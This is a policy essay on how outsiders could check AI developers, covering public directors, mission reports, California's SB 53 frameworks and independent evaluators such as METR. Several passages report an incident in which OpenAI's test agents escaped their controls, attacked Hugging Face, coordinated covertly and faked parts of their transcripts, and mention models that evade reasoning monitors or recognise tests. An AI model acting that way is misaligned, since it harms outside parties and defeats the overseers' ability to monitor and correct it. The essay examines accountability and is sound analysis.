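Israel's commissioner for future generations had strong formal protections. The law, reprinted in an account by the Knesset Commission for Future Generations (2016), gave him a five-year term and let parliament's Speaker dismiss him only for misconduct, incapacity or a serious conviction. He saw every bill, could attend any committee meeting, and could demand documents from ministries and state companies. Committees also had to give him reasonable time to prepare an opinion.

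This last right was the strongest, because a commissioner who needed more time could hold up a bill. According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), the only commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, rarely used the right and did so behind the scenes, since delay risked annoying everyone. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* cites the view that he had an informal veto over legislation. Members of parliament could not easily dismiss Shoham, but they abolished the office, objecting to its cost and its authority to interfere in their work.

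Hungary's commissioner had broader powers, including a role in court cases about the environment. The post lost its independence when a new constitution combined the specialised ombudsmen under one commissioner. A deputy with weaker powers took over the work for future generations.

John and MacAskill conclude from Israel and Hungary that offices with decisive powers are currently too partisan to survive a change of government. They may be right, but two cases are weak evidence, and Hungary's is ambiguous. Its government merged all the specialised ombudsmen, so the future-generations office might have disappeared even without decisive powers. Weak bodies get abolished too. In 1995 the US Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced about 750 studies and could not block anything. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff had rated its reports as useful or very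 useful.

Each of the three bodies depended on a legislature that could close it at any time. Strong powers probably gave politicians in Israel a reason to do so, but they also needed the opportunity. A developer that wanted its public director to last would have to deny its board and shareholders that opportunity. It could write the seat into its charter and require an outside body's consent to remove it. Even Anthropic's investors, with billions of dollars at stake, kept their seat on its board for only about three years.

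### What a weak office can do

The Welsh commissioner is the main example of an office that has lasted. *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026) explains that 55 public bodies have to set long-term objectives and that the commissioner, who serves for seven years, advises them and checks their progress. Derek Walker has held the post since 2023 and stayed in it when a new party took over the Welsh government in May 2026. In *A Warning from the Future* (Walker, 2026), he urged the new ministers to avoid short-term fixes.

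His strongest power is to investigate a public body, which must then give him evidence and respond to his recommendations. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by a committee of the Welsh parliament, found that commissioners had used this power only twice, both times before Walker took office. Walker told the committee that public bodies don't have to carry out what he recommends. (Minnis describes a somewhat stronger duty, to take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations.)

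Nobody has successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision, either. In evidence to the committee reported by the Caerphilly Observer, a professor pointed out that the official letter on the Welsh government's decision to scrap a motorway, the M4 relief road, didn't give the Act as a reason. Supporters have sometimes credited the Act with that decision. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future generations don't have a vote* (2026) claims more success, including a change that made the government consider all types of pollution. An office will naturally describe its own record generously, but the officials it persuaded might not want to publicise its influence.

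A government can also leave a weak office short of money without abolishing it. The Welsh government funds the commissioner, and accounting rules have stopped him from saving money from one year to the next for a large investigation. The committee called this unacceptable. It recommended that the next Welsh government consider changing the law so that parliament would appoint and fund the commissioner and he could start legal challenges.

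The School of International Futures, which studies long-term policy, told the committee that Wales had struck a balance between support and scrutiny that most other countries had missed. Several Welsh public bodies also fear that stronger enforcement would replace cooperation with box-ticking. An AI developer's board might also respond to polite advice when little money is at stake. But if the spokesperson objected to a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars, ignoring her advice would be much easier than following it.

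### How AI companies have consulted the public

OpenAI and Anthropic have asked members of the public mostly about how a model should behave, and hardly at all about how the company should behave.

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The ten winners tested methods such as online deliberation, and OpenAI said from the start that the results would not bind it. It then set up a team to work on public input. In August 2025 this work produced a survey of more than 1,000 people, who ranked possible model answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and changed some passages but declined to change others.

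OpenAI's nonprofit commission advised on how the company's charity could help people, but it had no power to decide who controlled the company or when a model was safe enough to release. OpenAI created the commission in April 2025, while it was negotiating its restructuring, and appointed advisers who included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta. They gathered views from more than 500 nonprofit and community leaders and reported in July. OpenAI responded with a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community groups.

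Anthropic's experiment most closely traced how public opinion could shape a model. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to ask about 1,000 American adults what rules an AI model should follow. They voted on one another's suggestions, casting 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements, or about 35 per person. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written for Claude.

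Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in a standard test covering nine social categories, and did equally well at language and mathematics. The company didn't adopt the public constitution for Claude, but it later added one principle from this research, which encourages respect for people with disabilities.

The disability principle shows that a thousand people can identify a problem that a company's staff have missed. But the method favoured statements on which different groups agreed, and the researchers left out divisive ones, including some about whether the common good should come before individual liberty. Leaving those out is sensible when writing rules for a chatbot that has to serve everybody. The same method would be little help in deciding on a release that benefits users and endangers non-users,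 because that decision has to address a conflict between groups.

In each of these exercises, the company also chose the question and decided what to do with the answer. Even the Welsh commissioner can choose whom to investigate and require a reply. A developer could give a standing panel the same two rights without changing its board.

### Proposals for a public or worker seat

AI companies have recently become more willing to share their wealth with the public than to share control. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, describe competing plans for sharing wealth. Anthropic's 5% fund and earlier promises by its founders and staff together earmark roughly 20% of the company for good causes. Altman has suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI, through a fund that could pay returns to Americans.

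At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in December, Altman's 5% would be worth $62.5 billion. But the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint the directors, so the stake would give the government very little say. At Comsat, by contrast, the President chose three directors without owning any shares on the public's behalf. A public stake, like the Foundation's shares, would give its owner a reason to want OpenAI to grow, though only a weak reason to rush any single release.

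Proposals for board seats are rarer. Two bills in the US Senate, the Reward Work Act and the Accountable Capitalism Act, would have let workers elect a third and 40% respectively of the directors of large companies in any industry. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) calls for worker and community organisations to have the resources to take part wherever key decisions about AI are made. Austin wants AI governance to be representative, transparent and accountable, and points out that nobody elected Altman to decide how much harm the world should accept in exchange for AI's benefits. Both pieces make a stronger case for public influence in general than for any particular board seat.

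Companies worry a lot that a public director would leak information, and a director with thousands of constituents does have more people to talk to. This objection is easier to answer than some others. German worker directors have had full access to boardroom information for decades, and Jäger and colleagues found no sign that companies changed their legal form or delayed registering to avoid having them. Companies that expected ruinous leaks would surely have tried to avoid them. Leaking details of an unrepaired security flaw is more dangerous than leaking a plan to close a factory, so a developer could reasonably limit who sees those details, as long as the same limits applied to every director.

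Deadlock is a problem only if the public director has a veto. A milder power could be modelled on the Israeli commissioner's right to enough time. The director could delay a release once, for two weeks, and require the other directors to answer her objections in writing before they voted again. OpenAI chose to delay parts of Astra by several weeks, so it could evidently manage a two-week delay. However, a rival might release its own model in the meantime, or the director might use the delay every time to win concessions on something unrelated.

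Capture is more likely to happen slowly, through friendliness, than through bribery. The director would spend her working life with the company's executives and depend on them to explain how the models work. After a few years, she might come to see the company's problems as her own. Short terms would help, but she would have to leave about when she began to understand the test reports. A panel of 100 people would be harder to win over than one director, but the company could ignore it more easily.

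This leaves the objection that a single public director would be a token, who made the board look more legitimate while the others outvoted her. That could weaken the case for stricter laws. The German results partly support this objection. She could reduce the problem by publishing her dissents, because the company would be embarrassed if it overruled her and then had an accident. But she could only dissent from decisions that came before the board. In July 2026, the people in charge of OpenAI's tests did not realise they had a serious safety problem, and a director representing Hugging Face would probably have learned about the attack only when Hugging Face did.

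## Public reporting on the mission

A director can raise only the problems that reach the board, but anyone can read about problems in a published report, including an engineer at Hugging Face, a journalist or a state official. OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that it would report publicly on its mission at least once a year. By early December 2026, more than 13 months after the restructuring, it did not seem to have published the first report.

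### How disclosure is meant to protect people

Public reporting can protect people outside the company only if it reveals how the company behaved and somebody with the power to respond reads it and acts. The company's leaders also have to expect that response when they make decisions.

In the earlier example of a month's safety work, the developer gained $17 million by releasing its model at once. Let *d* be the chance that its published reports reveal this choice, *r* the chance that customers, investors or officials then react, and *L* the loss they impose. Disclosure makes the early release unprofitable only if *drL* exceeds $17 million. If *d* is one half and *r* is one fifth, *L* must exceed $170 million.

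All three numbers can be low. A company can't report what it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. The people a decision endangers rarely have the time to read a technical report or the power to punish the company. Readers who do have that power may object to caution. Some of OpenAI's users threatened to leave after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and a shareholder who reads about a costly delay may sell, so disclosure can make caution more expensive.

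J. Haskell Murray, a legal scholar, found that few of the American benefit corporations he checked had published the reports that state laws required of them. A duty to publish evidently does little if nobody follows up on missing reports.

Hans Christensen and colleagues studied a more successful reporting requirement. American law began requiring listed companies that owned mines to include safety records in their financial reports, although the government already published those records. Safety violations and injuries then fell at these companies' mines, compared with mines whose owners did not have to report. Showing investors information that was already public apparently changed how the companies behaved. Mines are an easy case, though, because injuries are fairly simple to count and government inspectors record the violations, whereas an AI developer mostly decides for itself what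 counts as an incident.

### The reporting duties compared

| Duty | Reader | Frequency | Content | If the company fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's public benefit statement | Shareholders | Periodic | How the company has served its public benefit and the people it affects | Outsiders have no claim |
| OpenAI's mission report | Everyone | At least once a year | Progress toward the mission | No set penalty, but the state can go to court |
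| Safety framework under California's SB 53 | Everyone | A standing document | How the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Incident reports under SB 53 | California regulators | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Harm from unauthorised access to a model or loss of control over it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Stock market filings | Investors and the securities regulator | At listing, then quarterly and annually | Whatever matters to investors | Investors can sue, and the regulator can act |

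The statement Delaware requires goes to shareholders, who are best able to act on it but have the least financial reason to complain if the company does too little for outsiders. Until recently, outsiders struggled to get even basic documents. Willison (2026) found Anthropic's certificates of incorporation in an online folder shared by Zach Stein-Perlman, an outsider who had obtained them from the state. The certificates show that Anthropic's purpose in 2021 was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that the company later changed this to humanity's long-term benefit.

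SB 53 applies to AI developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to Fortune (2026), they generally have to report an incident when unauthorised access or loss of control leads to injury or damage. By that description, a company would usually not have to report an escape that harmed nobody. OpenAI might not have had to report the agents that one of its teams caught communicating in May, although a report then would have been far more useful than one in July.

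The law's maximum fine, $1 million, is also small. OpenAI takes in that much revenue about every 13 minutes at its third-quarter rate. The fine would not deter the early release in the example above, even if the company were certain to be caught and fined.

Stock market filings are backed by a stronger penalty, but they are written for investors. Anthropic states on the cover of its October filing that it has a "novel capital and corporate governance structure", and it discusses that structure among the risks of buying the shares. Such a filing covers harm to outsiders mainly as far as the harm could cost the company money, which is *spH* in the earlier notation, but outsiders need to know about *pH*. The cover also carries a warning that the securities regulator has not judged whether the document is accurate.

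American charities file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which anyone can read. Fortune (2026) compared nine returns from OpenAI's nonprofit and found that the nonprofit had changed its mission statement six times, finally dropping every reference to safety. Outsiders could notice the change because charities answer the same question about their mission every year. The legal mission, however, seems not to have changed. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) still describes it as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology, and the restructuring agreements left the mission in the nonprofit's certificate as it was. *OpenAI Report Card* therefore probably goes too far in concluding that OpenAI removed safety from its mission.

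### OpenAI's missing mission report

A single sentence of the agreement with the California Attorney General requires the company to publish reports, at least annually, that "demonstrate its progress" toward the mission, which assumes there will be progress. The company writes the reports, not the Foundation that supervises it. The agreement gives no date for the first report, no list of contents and no penalty for failing to publish one, though either side can take a dispute to the state court in San Francisco.

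Not For Private Gain confirmed in September 2026 that no report had come out and expected one soon after the restructuring's first anniversary in late October. OpenAI could argue that "annually" allows it some time after the year ends to write the report, as companies have when they prepare their accounts. A few weeks' delay would matter more than in an ordinary year because this was the year of the Hugging Face attack. The public still has no mission report explaining what the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) did, what resources it had, or how directors handled their conflicts of interest.

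The attorneys general may know more than the public does. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. OpenAI must also give the office timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission. These private meetings could protect outsiders well because the attorney general has legal powers that the public lacks. Delaware's attorney general formally represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

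California doesn't seem to have got all the information it wanted from the meetings. In the lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. This is one side's account, and companies under investigation often have legal reasons to limit what they hand over. But if an official with subpoena powers can't get a full list of incidents, a voluntary report is unlikely to include one.

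Lawyers and campaigners critical of OpenAI have followed its restructuring closely, but so much is hidden that they could confirm its compliance with only five of the 20 commitments they checked in the restructuring agreements. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant on those five, which include keeping its headquarters in California, and "presumed compliant" on eight, usually because nothing public suggested a breach. It rated three potentially noncompliant and one partially compliant, and it could not yet settle the other three.

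The evidence for one of the five confirmed items, the SSC's power to delay models, is the committee chair's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. Much of what the public knows about executives' stakes in OpenAI's business partners came from the same case. Outsiders have so far learned more about OpenAI's governance from a rival's lawsuit than from any report on its mission, and they can't count on another such lawsuit.

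OpenAI publishes a lot on other subjects, including long safety reports released with its models and a technical report in August on the Hugging Face attack. These reports give much more detail about what the models did than about who in the company knew of a danger, who objected, and who decided to continue.

Anthropic has already published a report on its mission, although apparently no agreement like OpenAI's required it to. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) promises an annual "honest accounting" and sets out five goals, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone. Its foreword begins with good things that people have done with Claude, such as finding more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. That work by security teams helps many people who have never used an AI model. But a company could produce an impressive list of benefits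 in a year when it also ignored its own safety staff, so readers also need to know about the company's decisions.

### Two frameworks, one of them enforceable

SB 53 lets a company write its own safety rules and then requires it to follow them. OpenAI already had such rules in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, but in May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy SB 53 and European rules. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices that go beyond the law.

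| Subject | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | The company's own policy | SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow it |
| A model with "Critical" capabilities | Stop further development | Do not deploy while the remaining risk is too high |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered "in some cases", for risks from getting around oversight |
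| Outside experts | Work with them on testing | May ask for their input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges threats, capability levels and safeguards | Makes recommendations that inform the decision |
| Loss of control | No separate category | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework "watered-down". That is fair for most of the table. The difference over internal models matters most, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. The newer framework might have covered them anyway, since they escaped their controls, but the words "in some cases" leave OpenAI room to argue otherwise. The newer framework is broader on loss of control. The older one covers the danger of AI speeding up AI research, but has no general category for a model that its developer can't direct or shut down.

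The narrower promises are probably narrower because breaking them carries penalties. If OpenAI promises in the *Preparedness Framework* to stop development and then carries on, it loses some trust, but if the promise is in the document that SB 53 covers, it also breaks the law. A careful lawyer would advise putting the ambitious promises in the first document and the safe ones in the second. The wording of the newer framework fits this explanation, since it aims at "baseline legal requirements" and uses its risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable".

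Other explanations are possible. The newer framework had to fit two sets of legal definitions, which could account for some of its narrower scope. The fine is too small to worry OpenAI much, although an official finding of a violation could embarrass the company before a stock market listing and help people suing it. Voluntary promises also carry some legal risk, since California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards.

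A larger fine alone would probably make this problem worse, because it would give companies a stronger reason to promise less. It would work better if the law also set minimum contents for a framework, such as coverage of every internal test of a model that might attack other people's computers, so that companies couldn't avoid fines by leaving those promises out.

### The Midas Project's complaints

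The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Its first complaint, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had reached the "High" cybersecurity level in the *Preparedness Framework*. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released it without the required safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the critics had misread the framework, but admitted that its wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had tried to clarify the rule in the safety report it released with the same model, a time when it could easily choose an interpretation that suited the release.

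The September complaint relies on the newer framework, which sorts models into three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for its three major releases since May (a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra). The Midas Project counts these omissions as at least three violations. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said of AI companies, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", and argued that they must then follow those rules.

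OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It pointed to its published safety reports and repeated that the *Preparedness Framework* was the foundation of its approach.

The complaint is strongest on loss of control. Readers can roughly work out Astra's cybersecurity tier because the "Critical" rating in the older framework closely resembles Tier 3 in the newer one. They can't do this for loss of control, which the older framework mostly leaves out. A Tier 2 model can reliably avoid detection, even when the developer monitors its written reasoning. After the events of July, people outside OpenAI had good reason to ask whether Astra could avoid detection this way.

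OpenAI's best defence is probably that the passages describing the tiers commit it to reviewing them and documenting why the remaining risk is acceptable, but not to publishing the result. The dispute may therefore depend on how much of the assessment SB 53 requires a company to make public. Even if OpenAI wins that argument, outsiders can't tell whether it assessed Astra for loss of control and kept the result private, or never assigned a tier.

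### What a useful mission report would contain

Not For Private Gain lists eight topics for OpenAI's first report, including the SSC's role in the Hugging Face attack, how directors handle their duties to two boards, and what OpenAI has done to prepare for its promise to stop competing with a safer project. It also wants specific figures for the committee's resources, so that readers can compare one year with the next. The following specimen list turns these topics, and the gaps in the other reports, into items that an outsider could check:

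- each delay or extra safeguard that the SSC requested, with the model, the length of the delay and the general reason
- each time executives released a model or restarted a test against the advice of the SSC or the Safety Advisory Group, and why
- each loss of control during testing, with the dates on which staff noticed it, the SSC heard about it and OpenAI told anyone affected
- the number of people who work for the SSC, and how many of them the company can dismiss
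- each director's and executive's stake in companies that do business with OpenAI, and the decisions from which they stepped aside
- each released model's rating in every category of both frameworks, including any category that OpenAI did not assess
- each safety promise that OpenAI dropped, weakened or failed to keep during the year
- the claims in the report that outsiders checked, and any that they disputed

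A public report could include an entry like this invented one: "In March the committee asked for a delay because monitoring did not cover all internal tests. The company agreed and released the model 24 days later." Readers would learn far more from this than from the SSC chair's testimony that the committee had twice requested delays, and it would reveal no security secrets.

*OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years, including the Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack. The staffing item, a yearly count of staff by task, would help to show whether the company abandoned that work or the same people now do it elsewhere.

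Some of these numbers could mislead. If the SSC requested no delays, the models may have been safe, or the committee may have been timid or badly informed. Readers would have to compare the number of delays with the number of incidents and how quickly the committee learned of them. A company could also improve its record by counting fewer events as incidents, so it would need to publish its definition of an incident and keep to it.

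A more serious objection is that publishing overruled advice could make the advice worse. Members of the Safety Advisory Group might soften their warnings to avoid embarrassing the people who appoint them, or executives might ask for advice only in conversation. Describing the disagreement in general terms several months later, without names, would reduce this risk but not remove it. Some loss of candour seems worth accepting, because advice gives outsiders little protection if executives can ignore it without anyone finding out.

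Reporting incidents that involve unrepaired security flaws needs more care. Public Citizen, a consumer group, proposed in 2024 that OpenAI report twice a year to an independent expert board, which would report to California's attorney general and publish brief public reports. The experts could then read details that would help an attacker if OpenAI published them. The four outside groups named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* might help with the last item on the list, if they were free to publish their disagreements.

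Who writes the report also matters. The company will want to look good, and all but two of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Those two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, serve on the SSC. They could write the pages about the committee themselves and publish them without the company's approval, apart from a check for security secrets.

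## Independent review of decisions and safety claims

Even a report written by members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would rest largely on what the company's staff told them. An outside reviewer can check the company's account by examining the underlying test results and computer logs and questioning the people behind it. This protects people outside the company only if the reviewer sees the relevant evidence and has no strong reason to please the company.

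Independent review can take three forms. An auditor or model evaluator checks facts, such as whether a model can break into a well-protected system. An appeals body decides whether the company made the right choice. An incident investigator works out what went wrong and why.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, checked facts at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It also worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the attack on Hugging Face. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has an outside appeals body for its release decisions. The closest precedent is the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram.

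| | METR at Anthropic (facts) | Meta's Oversight Board (decisions) | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (incident) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer | Anthropic | Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped choose the other members | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR, with free use of Anthropic's models | A trust that Meta funds | METR, with free use of OpenAI's models |
| Access | Internal data and staff interviews | Case files and Meta's answers to questions | Agents' messages and transcripts, and staff interviews |
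| Are findings public? | Yes, after Anthropic's redactions | Yes | Yes, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Do they bind the company? | No | On single posts, but not on policy | No |

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how a reviewer's position affects honesty comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors need technical qualifications, can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor, often for less than a full set of measurements would cost.

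Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
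- Independent technical agencies made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Each reading had a 20% chance of a repeat check.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate these checks showed their readings to be.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or 80%, to about 6%. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully on the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

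The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. Those plants faced the greatest risk from honest reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

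### What Gujarat implies for AI

AI developers now choose most of their own evaluators and negotiate what those evaluators will examine. They can also decline to invite a strict evaluator back, whereas a Gujarat plant in the new system couldn't get rid of a strict auditor. METR refuses payment from the companies it assesses, which removes one source of pressure. But it still needs access that only those companies can give, and it acknowledges that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies".

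A similar system for AI would have large developers pay into a common pool. A public body would assign each developer an evaluator from an approved list, and a second evaluator would repeat a random selection of the tests. Suppose a favourable report would bring the first evaluator $1 million of future work and had a one-in-five chance of being checked. Being caught would have to cost the evaluator more than $5 million to make a dishonest report unprofitable, or more than $10 million if checks detected dishonesty only half the time. Assigning evaluators at random avoids most of this problem, because the developer can no longer promise the evaluator more work.

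The comparison with pollution is weakest on the repeat checks. A pollution reading can be compared with a legal limit, but two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model's safeguards are good enough. METR reports that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. If an evaluator's pay depended on agreeing with a second evaluator, she might report what she expected the other to conclude, not her own view. Models can also sometimes recognise when they are being tested, so an unannounced visit may not reveal how they normally behave.

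AI also has only a handful of leading developers, and few groups can test their best models. Choosing evaluators at random wouldn't achieve much if there were only three and two of them had close friends at the company. Gujarat's regulator could also fine or close a plant, whereas a developer that gets a bad report mostly risks embarrassment. Better evaluators would give the public more accurate information about a dangerous model, but somebody would still need the power to stop its release.

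### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, created the Oversight Board after years of criticism that its executives had too much power over what people could say online. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019, and in 2022 it promised another $150 million. The trust pays the board's members and staff. Its trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for ruling against Meta.

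Users can appeal to Meta's Oversight Board when Meta removes a post or refuses to remove one. The board picks a few cases that raise wider questions, and Meta has to carry out the board's ruling on the post unless that would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, and Meta can ask it for an advisory opinion on a policy. Meta must respond publicly to this advice but doesn't have to follow it.

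By the end of 2021, Meta's Oversight Board had received more than a million appeals and decided 20 cases, overruling Meta in 14. By December 2025 it had made more than 300 recommendations and reported that Meta had carried out about three-quarters of them. In January 2026 it agreed to review a permanent ban on a user's account, a kind of case it had not taken before.

That is a respectable record, but the board depends on Meta for information. When the board reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in 2021, Meta refused to answer seven of its 46 questions and only partly answered two others. Later that year the board complained that Meta had not been "fully forthcoming" about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. The public learned the extent of that programme from leaked documents.

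Meta can also act before the board has a case to consider. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board criticised the changes as hasty in April, months after they took effect.

The Oversight Board's binding power covers decisions that cost Meta almost nothing, such as whether to restore a post. Holding back a model for a month could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer would probably resist giving an appeals body the final say over releases. It might accept binding rulings on narrower questions, such as whether it had met its own written conditions for restarting a test after losing control of a model. The body would also have to work much faster than the Oversight Board, which can take around 90 days to decide an ordinary case.

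An AI appeals body should let non-users bring cases too. Appeals to Meta's Oversight Board generally come from people with accounts, and a similar rule at OpenAI could have excluded the people whose data its agents reached. The trust that funds the board is easier to copy. Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, but the money will eventually run out, and Meta will then have to decide whether to provide more.

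Google's AI ethics council had no such protection. On 26 March 2019 the company announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, who were to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

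Closing the council was the easiest way for Google to end the dispute, because Google had given it no money of its own, no cases to decide and no power over any product. Better choices of members might have avoided that dispute, but an appeals body that overrules a profitable release will cause bigger ones.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Their job would include reporting incidents and verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments. This is the only one of Amodei's proposals for slowing the race between developers that Mowshowitz expects the company to carry out alone.

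Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why location matters. Outside evaluators used to test a model mostly just before its release, which is too late to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face attack and reveals little about whether a company monitors its internal tests. (Apollo, which also evaluates AI models, has been preparing to do this kind of work, so it stands to benefit.)

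Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving this access. Sizov reports that the team has six researchers, with company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

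Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the unit doing the evaluations might feel less secure.

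In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the AI writer SE Gyges (2026) rejects the whole arrangement, arguing that METR lacks independence and staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

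Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic likens its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't dismiss them. Anthropic's safety policy also leaves Anthropic a lot of control over formal reviews. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy requires a third party to review a risk report only if the model is "highly capable" (a very high bar) and Anthropic itself considers the report significantly redacted.

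But METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May 2026, it published a review that found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the report. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Gujarat's auditors rarely gave their clients such unwelcome news under the old system. However, METR could not make Anthropic act on its findings.

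### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

The METR and Redwood inquiry had unusually good access to the agents' side of the attack. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. They read, mostly with AI help, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

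OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and gave them over four times as many transcripts. To check whether the new set was complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to its author. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

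Some of the investigation's limits came from the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained small sections that agents had deliberately faked. The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI had deactivated the research model that did most of the damage, so the investigators couldn't question it.

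OpenAI set other limits on the review. It restricted the period to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs of trouble in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged them. OpenAI added the last question. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation.

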